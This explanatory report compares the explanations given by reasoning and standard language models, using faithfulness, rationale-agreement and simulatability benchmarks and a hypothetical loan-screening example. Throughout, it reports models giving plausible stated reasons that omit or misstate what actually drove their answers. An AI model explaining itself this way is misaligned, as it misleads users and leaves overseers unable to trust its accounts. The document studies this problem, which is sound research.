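# Do reasoning models explain their answers better than standard models?

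## What is a reasoning model, and what would count as a better explanation?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each new token from all the text before it. A standard model begins its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a long stretch of working, often thousands of tokens. Developers build reasoning models because the working raises accuracy on problems in mathematics, programming and science. Both kinds of model also give reasons for their answers. Working for longer doesn't automatically make a model explain itself better, partly because "better" can mean several things, and an explanation can be better in one sense but not in another.

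In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. Its policy is to refuse anyone whose existing repayments take up more than 40% of income. One applicant earns 4,000 euros a month, already repays 1,800 of it, and lives in a district where many borrowers have defaulted. The model refuses the loan and explains that existing repayments take up 45% of the applicant's income, which leaves too little for another loan. The explanation is clear and sensible, but when the bank's engineers halve the repayments on the form and run the model again, it still refuses. When they restore the repayments and change only the district, it approves the loan, which shows that the refusal depended on the district, a factor the explanation didn't mention.

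### How each kind of model arrives at an answer

Standard models here are instruction-tuned, meaning that a developer has further trained a general text-prediction model to follow requests. Given the loan application, such a model may produce "Refused" as its first word. If so, it has to reach the verdict in the computation that produces that word, before it writes any reasons. A user can instead ask the model to work step by step before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. This technique dates from 2022 and, according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), substantially improved performance on a range of reasoning tasks. With this prompting, the model might write a paragraph about income and repayments, which becomes part of the text from which it computes the verdict.

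A reasoning model does the same thing without being asked, and at far greater length, because its training rewarded or demonstrated it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, describes a stage in which the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the approaches that fail. OpenAI says this stage can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The text the model writes during this stage is called the reasoning trace.

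Many models come with a thinking mode, a setting that switches the reasoning stage on or off or sets its length. OpenAI's version is a scale of "reasoning effort" that runs, depending on the model, from none to max. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 has thinking on by default and lets the user turn it off. Some of the newest models no longer allow this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the setting "none", and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to disable thinking. The most obvious experiment is to run one model twice, with the reasoning stage on and then off, but nobody outside the companies can do this with these models. Researchers can instead compare sibling models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but these may differ in more than the reasoning stage.

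Most reasoning models learn to write out their working through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on questions with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in unusual detail. The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question. A fixed rule compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the submitted code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to attempts that put their working between the required tags. Training then made attempts with above-average rewards for their group more likely. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer although nothing in the reward asked for length. Apart from the tag requirement, this was outcome-only training, because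 the reward did not depend on whether the working was sound or whether a person could follow it. The traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of readable working, a reward for keeping to one language, and a late stage in which a separate model scored helpfulness. That score covered only the final summary addressed to the user, not the trace.

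Distillation from traces takes less computation. A developer collects the output of a strong reasoning model and trains a smaller model to imitate both the reasoning and the answers, with no trial and error and no reward. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1, using existing Qwen and Llama models as the students. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) repeats a comparison in which imitation worked better than direct reinforcement learning: a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single try, against 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning. Distilled models count as reasoning models because they also write a long trace before they answer. They also learn to reproduce any faults in the teacher's traces.

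### Trace, summary and explanation

A reasoning model can leave three texts behind, and studies that claim to measure "the model's explanation" have used more than one of them.

A reasoning model produces a reasoning trace before its answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read the full trace. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' traces.

Those companies instead offer a summary of the trace. Anthropic states that a separate model writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw text. With its recent models, developers receive the summary only if they request it. Several Claude models may also refuse to copy their reasoning into the reply if asked.

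The explanation, or justification, is the part of the reply that gives the user reasons for the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines "justification" as the reasoning or explanation that the user sees, excluding any hidden chain of thought. A reply may contain no explanation. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for the capital of France. The reasoning summary runs to several sentences and includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, but the message is only "The capital of France is Paris."

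Now suppose the bank's model is a reasoning model. Its trace might discuss the district for a page, the summary might reduce that page to "considering risk factors", and the letter to the applicant might mention only repayments. A researcher would judge the model candid from its trace but not from the letter. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between traces and stated reasons in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They planted sentences in the traces of reasoning models and the answers changed accordingly, but when asked about the change, the models mostly gave unrelated reasons.

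Few users will read the trace, even where they can get it. *ReTrace* (2025) describes raw traces as rarely readable at scale, and its 18 participants summarized a model's strategy better, and with less mental effort, from a structured display than from the raw text. Most people will rely on the explanation in the reply, so this report mainly compares those explanations, and results about traces need to be labeled as such.

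### Which comes first, the answer or the reasons

A model computes each token from the tokens already written, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Sun (2026) sorts systems into three designs on this basis in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen.

In the first, the model explains and then answers. The bank's model would discuss the application and end with "refused". Prompting a standard model to reason step by step produces this order. Because the reasons come first, they could have shaped the verdict, but this isn't guaranteed. Sun notes that a coherent chain of thought may still rationalize an answer after the fact.

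When the model answers before it explains, it has already written "refused" and then continues with text that fits that answer. Citing the 45% repayments fits it very well. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, warn that this order tends to make models fabricate their reasons.

They propose generating the answer and the explanation separately from a shared trace, so that neither is based on the other. They tested this on mortgage applications, using a small decision tree to represent the lender's rules. The model first writes a compressed trace such as "1,0,0,0,1", in which the last digit records the verdict and each of the others records an intermediate decision. On command, it then produces either the answer or the explanation. The explanation translates the digits into sentences saying that the loan is large relative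 to the property's value, that the income is below a threshold, and so on through to the outcome.

In a companion task, where models had to imitate a simple numerical classifier, the shared trace had a large effect. Without it, the separately generated answer and explanation from Microsoft's Phi-4 model pointed to the same class in 47.0% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. With it, they agreed in 99.5%. The explanations were already correct without the trace because they worked through the sum, but the direct answers were guesses. This agreement does not prove that the explanation reports the real cause of the answer. Cahlik and colleagues had also trained their models on correct traces and explanations for the task, which no one has for ordinary questions.

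Commercial reasoning models partly resemble the shared-trace design, because the trace comes first and everything after it depends on it. But the reply is one continuous text, so if it opens with the verdict, the explanation depends on that verdict as well as on the trace. The reasons in the bank's letter could come from the page about the district, or they could be what usually follows "we regret to inform you".

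### Four meanings of a better explanation

**Rationale agreement** is how far the stated reasons match those that experts, or a reference text, give for the same verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a mismatch, in which a model compares two replies to someone whose presentation went badly. The model correctly prefers the first reply but gives its bullet points as the reason, while the reference judgment cites its empathy. The paper calls the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons *spurious correctness*. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses "rationale consistency" for a closely related measure of agreement with human judgment.

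The loan explanation scores well on this measure because a credit officer at the bank would refuse the same applicant and give the same reason, the 45%. The measure compares one text with another, so it doesn't detect the district's role in the decision.

**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the model's answer. The loan explanation fails by this definition, no matter how many officers would have written the same sentence. Nobody can directly observe what determined a large model's answer, so every study of faithfulness relies on an indirect test.

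One such test is simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two patients whose records differ only in age. If a model diagnoses heart disease in one and not the other, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The observer, in this paper another language model, predicts the answer to the second input twice, once with the explanation and once without. The explanation's score is how much it improves the prediction. In the loan example, an observer who trusted the explanation would wrongly expect approval if the repayments fell by half, and would wrongly expect a change of district to make no difference.

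*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers have used the test on both explanations and traces, so the caution about which text a study scores applies here too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer must be a person or a language model standing in for one.

A fair objection to all these tests is that language models can be inconsistent. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can give different outputs to the same input on different runs, and that a trivial edit such as a missing comma can change its answer. If the bank's model were this inconsistent, no explanation could predict it well, and a low score would partly reflect that inconsistency. The tests are still useful, but they need to be run more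 carefully. The engineers in the loan case, for example, would need to repeat each run several times before they blamed the district.

**Error verifiability** is how well an explanation lets a reader tell whether the answer is right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues contrast it with simulatability, which concerns whether the reader can predict what the model would do with another input. For error verifiability, the reader only has to decide whether to trust the answer they were given.

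A second applicant from the same district also earns 4,000 euros but repays only 1,200 (30%). The model refuses again, this time against the bank's policy. A credit officer would see the mistake at once if the explanation stated that repayments of 30% leave too little room, but might well miss it if the explanation referred only to "existing commitments". Both explanations are unfaithful because they leave out the district. An unfaithful explanation can therefore still expose an error if it states the relevant facts.

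**Plausibility** is how convincing or reasonable an explanation seems, which depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis full of technical terms, which may persuade a patient but not a doctor who spots the flawed reasoning. Many studies measure plausibility by comparing the model's text with a human-written one, which makes it hard to distinguish from rationale agreement. Here, plausibility means only the reader's impression. The applicant with the 45% and the credit officer would probably both find the bank's letter convincing.

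These meanings can conflict in a single case. Suppose the model had truthfully told the first applicant that the refusal was due to the district. That explanation would be faithful, but it would differ from the credit officer's reasons, seem unfair to most readers, and possibly lead the officer to overturn a refusal that the bank's policy requires.

Researchers disagree about which meaning should come first. Zhu and colleagues set aside whether a justification reflects the model's true process and ask only what it does for the user. Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations that people can act on, but hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The loan case supports that claim, because an applicant who believed the letter would pay off half the debt, apply again, and be refused again. Zhu and colleagues' view seems to fit better for a credit officer who only has to approve or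 overturn today's decision.

### History: free-text explanations before reasoning models

Research on written explanations predates reasoning models. Early work on explaining language models mostly highlighted the input words that mattered for a prediction. From 2018, researchers also trained models to write out their reasons, using datasets such as e-SNLI, in which people had explained why one sentence does or does not follow from another. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes human-written explanations as the traditional gold standard for training and evaluation, but an imperfect one because annotators can be subjective and inconsistent.

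Once instruction-tuned models could explain their answers on request, researchers began to ask whether those explanations should be believed. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checked explanations against the models' own later behavior and found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that the push for explanations that please users might make them less faithful. Both papers predate DeepSeek-R1, so new tests are needed before applying their findings to reasoning models.

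A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. It is an open question whether the reasons it then gives the user are better than a standard model's. They would be better if they were closer to an expert's reasons, more accurately described what produced the answer, or made the model's mistakes easier to catch. The reasoning model might instead give much the same reasons as a standard model but answer correctly more often.

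## Do reasoning models give the right reasons for their right answers?

A model can pick the right answer and still give a poor reason for it. To measure how often that happens, researchers need a task with reference answers and reference reasons. Most of the evidence comes from one such task, in which a language model reads a user's request and two candidate responses, decides which response is better, and explains why. Developers use models in this role, known as judges, to rank chatbots and to supply the reward when they train other models. A judge's reasons matter in training because a judge that prefers the better response only for its bullet points will also reward bullet points in responses with no other merit.

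### How the R-Align benchmark scores reasons

In February 2026, Lai and colleagues released a benchmark, described in the R-Align paper, that combines three existing collections of response pairs. In HelpSteer3, human annotators had compared the two responses in each pair and commented on both. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference record only which response is better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference judgment for every pair. For HelpSteer3, it merged three annotators' assessments into one text and was told to treat their findings as fact. For the other two, it was given the correct verdict and told to explain it.

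Each judge then compares the same two responses. The judges write their analysis before their verdict, so even the standard models do some reasoning before they decide. Gemini 3 Pro identifies the decisive point in the reference, such as a factual error or an ignored instruction, looks for that point in the judge's analysis, and passes or fails the analysis as a whole. If the decisive point in the reference is a calculation error and the judge criticizes the tone instead, the analysis fails, even if its verdict matches the reference. A vague remark that one response is more detailed also fails.

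The benchmark reports three percentages. Label accuracy, L, is the share of all pairs on which the judge picks the better response. Spurious correctness, S, is the share of those correct verdicts whose analysis fails the check. The fidelity score, F, is the share of all pairs on which the verdict is correct and the analysis also passes. Since S covers only the correct verdicts, the three are related by

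F = L(1 − S).

DeepSeek-V3.2 in its standard "chat" form, for example, picked the better response in 75.9% of HelpSteer3 pairs. Its reasons were right for 75.1% of those correct verdicts, so it was right for the right reasons on 57% of all pairs (F = 75.9 × 0.751 = 57.0).

### Four models with and without thinking

Lai and colleagues tested four models, each in a standard and a thinking variant. Each table cell gives the standard variant's score, then the thinking variant's, in percent. A lower S is better.

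| Collection | Model | L | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | GPT-5 | 77.5 → 76.0 | 20.5 → 11.7 | 61.5 → 67.1 |
| HelpSteer3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 → 79.9 | 15.7 → 12.5 | 66.0 → 69.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-4B | 72.8 → 72.5 | 44.8 → 34.9 | 40.2 → 47.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9 → 77.5 | 24.9 → 29.5 | 57.0 → 54.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | GPT-5 | 93.4 → 92.6 | 10.3 → 3.4 | 83.7 → 89.4 |
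| RewardBench 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 93.1 | 9.4 → 5.1 | 83.0 → 88.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen3-4B | 85.3 → 87.8 | 27.4 → 19.3 | 61.9 → 70.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.2 → 91.9 | 13.9 → 18.9 | 77.7 → 74.5 |
| PPE-Preference | GPT-5 | 66.6 → 64.7 | 19.6 → 6.9 | 53.5 → 58.8 |
| PPE-Preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2 → 68.7 | 14.5 → 8.7 | 59.1 → 62.7 |
| PPE-Preference | Qwen3-4B | 60.4 → 61.5 | 44.8 → 33.7 | 33.3 → 40.8 |
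| PPE-Preference | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.4 → 66.8 | 24.0 → 26.2 | 50.5 → 49.2 |

Two of the published fidelity scores don't follow from the formula. With thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 should score 54.6 on HelpSteer3 instead of 54.0, and GPT-5 should score 60.2 on PPE-Preference instead of 58.8. Neither correction reverses a comparison.

For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B, the thinking variant gives the wrong reasons less often on all three collections. Better verdicts explain little of this improvement. GPT-5 picks the better response slightly less often with thinking, but its fidelity score rises because its reasons improve by more than its verdicts get worse. Out of 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, its standard variant would get 775 right, 159 of them for the wrong reasons, while its thinking variant would get 760 right, 89 of them for the wrong reasons.

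DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the opposite pattern. Its thinking variant would get 775 of 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs right instead of 759, but the number right for the wrong reasons would rise from 189 to 229. A developer who chose the thinking variant for its accuracy would get fewer correct verdicts with the right reasons. The same thing happens on the other two collections, although the change on PPE-Preference is small. Lai and colleagues conclude that thinking markedly reduces spurious correctness, but they cite only the other three models as examples and don't discuss DeepSeek-V3.2.

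Differences between models are often larger than the effect of thinking. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B with thinking gives the wrong reasons for 34.9% of its correct verdicts, more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, has an S of 37.9% on HelpSteer3 and does worse on all three collections than the standard variants of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. RRM-32B, a reasoning model built specifically for judging, has the worst score. On HelpSteer3 it is about as accurate as the general-purpose Qwen3-14B (74.7% against 74.1%), but it gives the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

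Some of the four comparisons isolate the effect of the reasoning stage better than others. If two variants share weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, any difference between them must come from the reasoning stage or the settings that go with it. Otherwise, it could also come from different training. Lai and colleagues don't say which variants share weights. The two Qwen3-4B variants are separate models, and the two GPT-5 variants probably are too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each appear to be one model with thinking switched on or off. If so, the two comparisons that best isolate the reasoning stage give opposite results, since thinking lowers S for Claude and raises it for DeepSeek.

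It is also unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro always checked the same kind of text. GPT-5's score must be based on the explanation in its reply, since OpenAI hides the trace, but the paper doesn't specify whether the check also covered the traces of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Including traces would have favored the thinking variants, because a long trace mentions many considerations and is more likely to include the decisive one. This possibility makes DeepSeek's result harder to dismiss and Qwen's improvement a little less certain.

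### Counting the reasons one by one

The Qwen team's *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, also from February 2026, replaces the pass-or-fail check with a count. The team took 1,000 response pairs from HelpSteer3, a quarter each from coding, science and technology, general conversation, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the human experts' comments on each pair into "atomic" points, each describing one specific fault, and dropped general remarks, such as that one response was better. The team kept pairs with three to seven points, 4.37 on average, and checked 93 of the conversions by hand.

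A judge lists its reasons in order of importance, up to a fixed number such as five, and then gives its verdict. Another language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, rates how fully each of the judge's reasons covers each human point, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The scoring then pairs up the two lists. Each reason can count toward only one human point, and each point can take only one reason. Among all the possible pairings, the one with the highest total rating counts. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is

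RC = (1/N) Σ (Mₖ / Hₖ),

where N is the number of response pairs, Hₖ is the number of human points for pair k, and Mₖ is the highest total rating for that pair. RC is therefore the average share of the experts' points that the judge recovers.

In one creative-writing case, the experts made three points, including that a story gave a dragon the same name as a familiar character. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash's only remark was that the response "has a Hinata dragon", which scored 0.25 on that point and 0 on the other two, for an overall score of 0.25 / 3, or about 0.08. The one-to-one rule also prevents a broad complaint, such as that a response ignores the instructions, from getting credit for several specific faults.

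Unlike spurious correctness, rationale consistency covers every pair, whether or not the verdict was correct, and gives credit for partial overlap. A judge that found the most important fault but missed three minor ones could pass Lai and colleagues' check with a rationale consistency of only 0.25.

The Qwen team tested 19 models, and even the best reached an RC of only around 0.4, which means that with several attempts per pair they found about two in five of the experts' points. The limit on the number of reasons explains little of the shortfall, because most pairs have no more than five points. The choice of points may explain more. GPT-5 was told to keep only faults, so a judge that justified its verdict by praising the better response would get no credit, even if the praise was sound. The paper also doesn't report a human score, which would show how many of one expert's points a second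 expert would mention. An RC of 0.4 leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons are wrong.

The comparison between two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, is the most relevant to reasoning. The two agree with the human verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency is almost 50% lower. In the paper's example, a user wants powerful ads for "Tips" with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a limit of 100. Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three labeled options under the heading "Under 100 Characters". The experts preferred B and made four points:

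- Response A leaves out the name "Tips".
- It uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads.
- It exceeds the limit of 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Both models also preferred B. The reasons o3-mini gave included that B's heading mentions the character limit, that its emoji make it more appealing, and that it separates the options clearly. None of these matches an expert's point, so o3-mini scored 0 out of 4. It accepted B's claim to be under 100 characters without checking either response's length. o3 scored 3 out of 4. It identified that A broke the limit and never named the product, and that B omitted the "in advance" wording, but it missed the point about hashtags.

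o3 and o3-mini are both reasoning models, so the presence of a reasoning stage can't explain the gap between them. A model can write a long trace before its verdict and still give superficial reasons. The paper uses "deceptive alignment" to mean a right verdict with wrong reasons. The phrase usually refers to a model hiding its goals from its developers, but there is no evidence here of an intention to deceive.

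The scores don't seem to depend much on which model does the matching. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced the Qwen model, the two sets of scores were almost identical (R² = 0.983). The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing cases that a different group of people had annotated (rank correlation 0.85). These checks show that the measurement is stable, but not how reasoning affects a given model, because the study doesn't compare any model with its reasoning stage on and off.

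### How good are the reference reasons?

In R-Align, Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons and decided whether other models' reasons matched them. R-Align also tested Gemini 3 Pro, which had by far the lowest spurious correctness on each collection: 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2, and 1.6% on PPE-Preference. These scores are not evidence of better reasons, because Gemini's reasons were compared with reasons it had written or compiled itself. The check may also favor any model whose reasons resemble Gemini's. Gemini 3 Pro is a reasoning model, so thinking might improve other models' scores partly by making their reasons sound more like Gemini's.

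The results give this concern some support. On HelpSteer3, where the reference reasons came from human comments, thinking reduced GPT-5's spurious correctness by 43%. On RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, where Gemini 3 Pro generated the reasons, the reductions were 67% and 65%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reductions on the three collections were 20%, 46% and 40%. Qwen3-4B shows the same pattern with smaller differences. The collections also differ in other ways, including difficulty, so the source of the reasons may not be the cause. Still, the HelpSteer3 results are safer to rely on, and they also show a benefit from thinking, though a smaller one.

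Another weakness of PPE-Preference is that Gemini 3 Pro's own verdicts match the labels on only 62.7% of the pairs, so for more than a third of them it had to justify a verdict that differed from its own. A judge that reached the labeled verdict for a good reason could easily fail to match such a justification.

Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's judgments with those of human annotators. The annotators examined 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which Qwen3-14B had chosen correctly, and decided whether its reasons agreed with the reference. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions were close to theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect). But the annotators used the same references, so this tests how reliably Gemini 3 Pro compares two texts, not how good its references are. The cases also all come from one model, so they can't show whether the check is more lenient toward thinking variants.

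Even a reference with no errors can leave out valid reasons. Someone might prefer the sympathetic reply about a bad presentation because it shows empathy or because it gives practical advice for that evening, and both reasons could be sound. If the reference includes only empathy, a judge that cites the advice counts as spuriously correct. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it mostly theoretical. They argue that strong models such as GPT-5 with thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail the check, which suggests that good judges arrive at the same reasons.

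That argument is weaker because agreement among models is not a good guide to agreement with people. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts and written reasons for 2,205 response pairs in seven languages, and tested twelve models on them. The five best model judges agreed with one another considerably more than with the humans (0.46 against 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. These figures only cover verdicts, but it's not obvious why models would share mistaken verdicts and not the reasons behind them.

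Mikhailov and colleagues also measured how much of the human reasoning appears in each judge's explanation. A separate program estimated how far each sentence of the annotator's explanation follows from the judge's text, which gives a "coverage" score out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, 39.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 36.4. GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 30.8, slightly below the standard models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which both scored 32.6. But GPT-5 matched the human verdicts more often than Llama did when neither had to give reasons (65.6% against 58.1%).

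These results shouldn't carry too much weight either. GPT-5 and Llama differ in far more than their reasoning, and the study didn't test any model both with and without thinking. Each human verdict came from one annotator, who may have left out other valid reasons, and the researchers did not check the coverage score against human judgment. Coverage was also much higher when the judge agreed with the human verdict (36 to 39) than when it disagreed (21 to 23), so a model can raise its average coverage just by being right more often, without giving better reasons when it is right.

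One way around incomplete references is to put a known flaw in an answer, so that the right reason for rejecting it doesn't depend on which reasons an annotator wrote down. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, started with correct answers to questions in medicine, law, mathematics and other fields. GPT-4o then wrote a second version of each answer with one deliberate flaw, such as an invented fact, reversed logic, or a missing qualification. The judge had to choose between the two versions. If it chose correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the judge's reasons identified the relevant error or difference.

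The results are too imprecise to rank the models. On the harder questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a supporting reason for 85.7% of its correct verdicts (95% confidence interval 57% to 100%), and GPT-4o-mini did so for 75.0% (25% to 100%). The study is more useful as a warning that scores covering only correct verdicts can mislead. GPT-4o-mini got so few pairs right that it gave both a correct verdict and a supporting reason on only 20.3% of all pairs, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues calculate this combined figure the same way as the fidelity score, by multiplying accuracy by the share of correct verdicts with good reasons.

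### An audit with no visible difference

People can also read the explanations and grade them directly. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models on tasks such as deciding whether a chatbot's answer encourages harm, reveals personal information, or damages a brand. They then audited a sample of explanations from three of the models. GPT-4o is a standard model, although the paper lists it as "reasoning". QwQ is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, and Qwen2.5 7B is a small standard model used as a baseline.

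With the best prompts in Biskupski and Kleber's study, GPT-4o and QwQ both gave high-quality explanations in up to 98% of cases, though the researchers had expected QwQ's reasoning step to improve its explanations. In the few cases that fell short, the model had interpreted the task differently from the human annotator. Qwen2.5 7B reached 80% to 86%. Some of its explanations were too general, and others didn't match its verdict.

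The tie is weak evidence that reasoning makes no difference. GPT-4o and QwQ come from different developers, so a weakness elsewhere in QwQ could have hidden a benefit from its reasoning stage. The tasks were also fairly easy, with only two possible verdicts each, and GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.96 on them. When almost every explanation passes an audit, the audit can't show which model explains better. The result does show that a standard model can explain simple verdicts about as well as anyone could want, which leaves little for a reasoning stage to improve on this kind of task.

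### Paired comparisons that stop short of the explanation

Several other studies compare models with and without thinking, but they measure verdicts or traces, not the reasons users see. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges with thinking on and off. Thinking made the 4-billion-parameter model 10.5 percentage points more accurate. On the "Chat Hard" category, where the differences between responses are subtle, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%.

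Part of that study bears indirectly on reasons. The researchers had another model make the worse response longer and measured how consistent the judge's verdicts were. Consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without. The thinking judge was apparently less likely to prefer a response for its length, which is a bad reason. But Jayarao and colleagues didn't compare the stated reasons with any reference, so this result doesn't show whether the thinking judge also explained its verdicts better.

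Thinking doesn't change verdicts on every task. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with and without thinking, using the same version of each model in both settings. Agreement between the models' moral verdicts was almost the same in both, at 0.78 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The amount of thinking varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. The thinking variants in the R-Align table could differ in a similar way without the table showing it, with one model reasoning for a sentence or two and another for several pages.

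The closest newer comparison, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), examines the reasoning itself. It covers 15,282 worked answers from 15 open-weight models, in matched thinking and standard variants where available. The researchers used step-by-step prompts where the benchmark provided them, so the standard models also wrote out their working. GPT-4o then labeled the faults in each worked answer, such as invalid steps, skipped steps, and reasoning built backward from the final answer.

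On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 fields, the thinking models' working contained a logical failure more often than the standard models' (51.1% against 41.4%). But when the working contained at least one fault of any kind, thinking models still answered correctly 16.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for standard models. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the figures were 40.8% and 17.8%. Standard models did better on LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, where they answered correctly in 24.5% of such cases, compared with 11.1% for thinking models.

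Nyandwi and colleagues found that self-correction was strongly associated with these recoveries. A model that notices and corrects its mistake has good grounds for its final answer, so a right answer after a faulty step is not necessarily spuriously correct. The model's explanation to the user could then give only the corrected argument, or it could repeat the mistake. The study doesn't show which happens, because the researchers scored the working and not the explanation.

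## Does more reasoning make an explanation a better guide to what the model will do?

An explanation can match an expert's reasons and still mislead the reader about how the model decides, as the bank's letter did. Anyone who relies on a model for more than one decision needs to know how it will handle the next case. Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps the reader predict that. By this measure, explanations from reasoning models help, but only about as much as those from standard models, and extra reasoning adds little.

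### How the prediction test works

In this test, an observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The first prediction is needed for comparison because observers can often guess correctly without the explanation. If a model refuses one applicant a loan and a second applicant earns less and owes more, anyone would predict another refusal, so a correct prediction wouldn't show that the explanation helped.

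A plain difference in accuracy makes some models look worse than they are. When observers already predict a model correctly 90% of the time, its explanations can add at most 10 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. An NSG of 1 (or 100%) means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and 0 means that they made no difference. A negative value means that observers would have done better without them.

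For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, observers predicted 72.50% of the answers correctly without the explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%. In 1,000 predictions, errors would fall from 275 to about 180. This is a net figure, because some explanations turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

### Eighteen models compared

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families. GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3 are reasoning models, while Google's Gemma 3 models have no reasoning stage. Each question had two possible answers and came from one of seven public datasets. Six hold records about people, which the models had to use to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee would quit, or whether a bank customer would open a deposit. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which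 a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

For the six sets of records, the second question described another person from the same dataset who differed from the first in at most two features. Using existing records avoids implausible combinations, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, 7,000 in all. Five language models served as observers, and the published scores are their averages. The models under test gave either their answer or their explanation first, at random.

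Every model's explanations helped the observers, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Here are ten of the 18 models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Reasoning stage | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | no | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 69.3 | 76.7 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | no | 71.6 | 81.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 72.9 | 82.1 | 33.9 |
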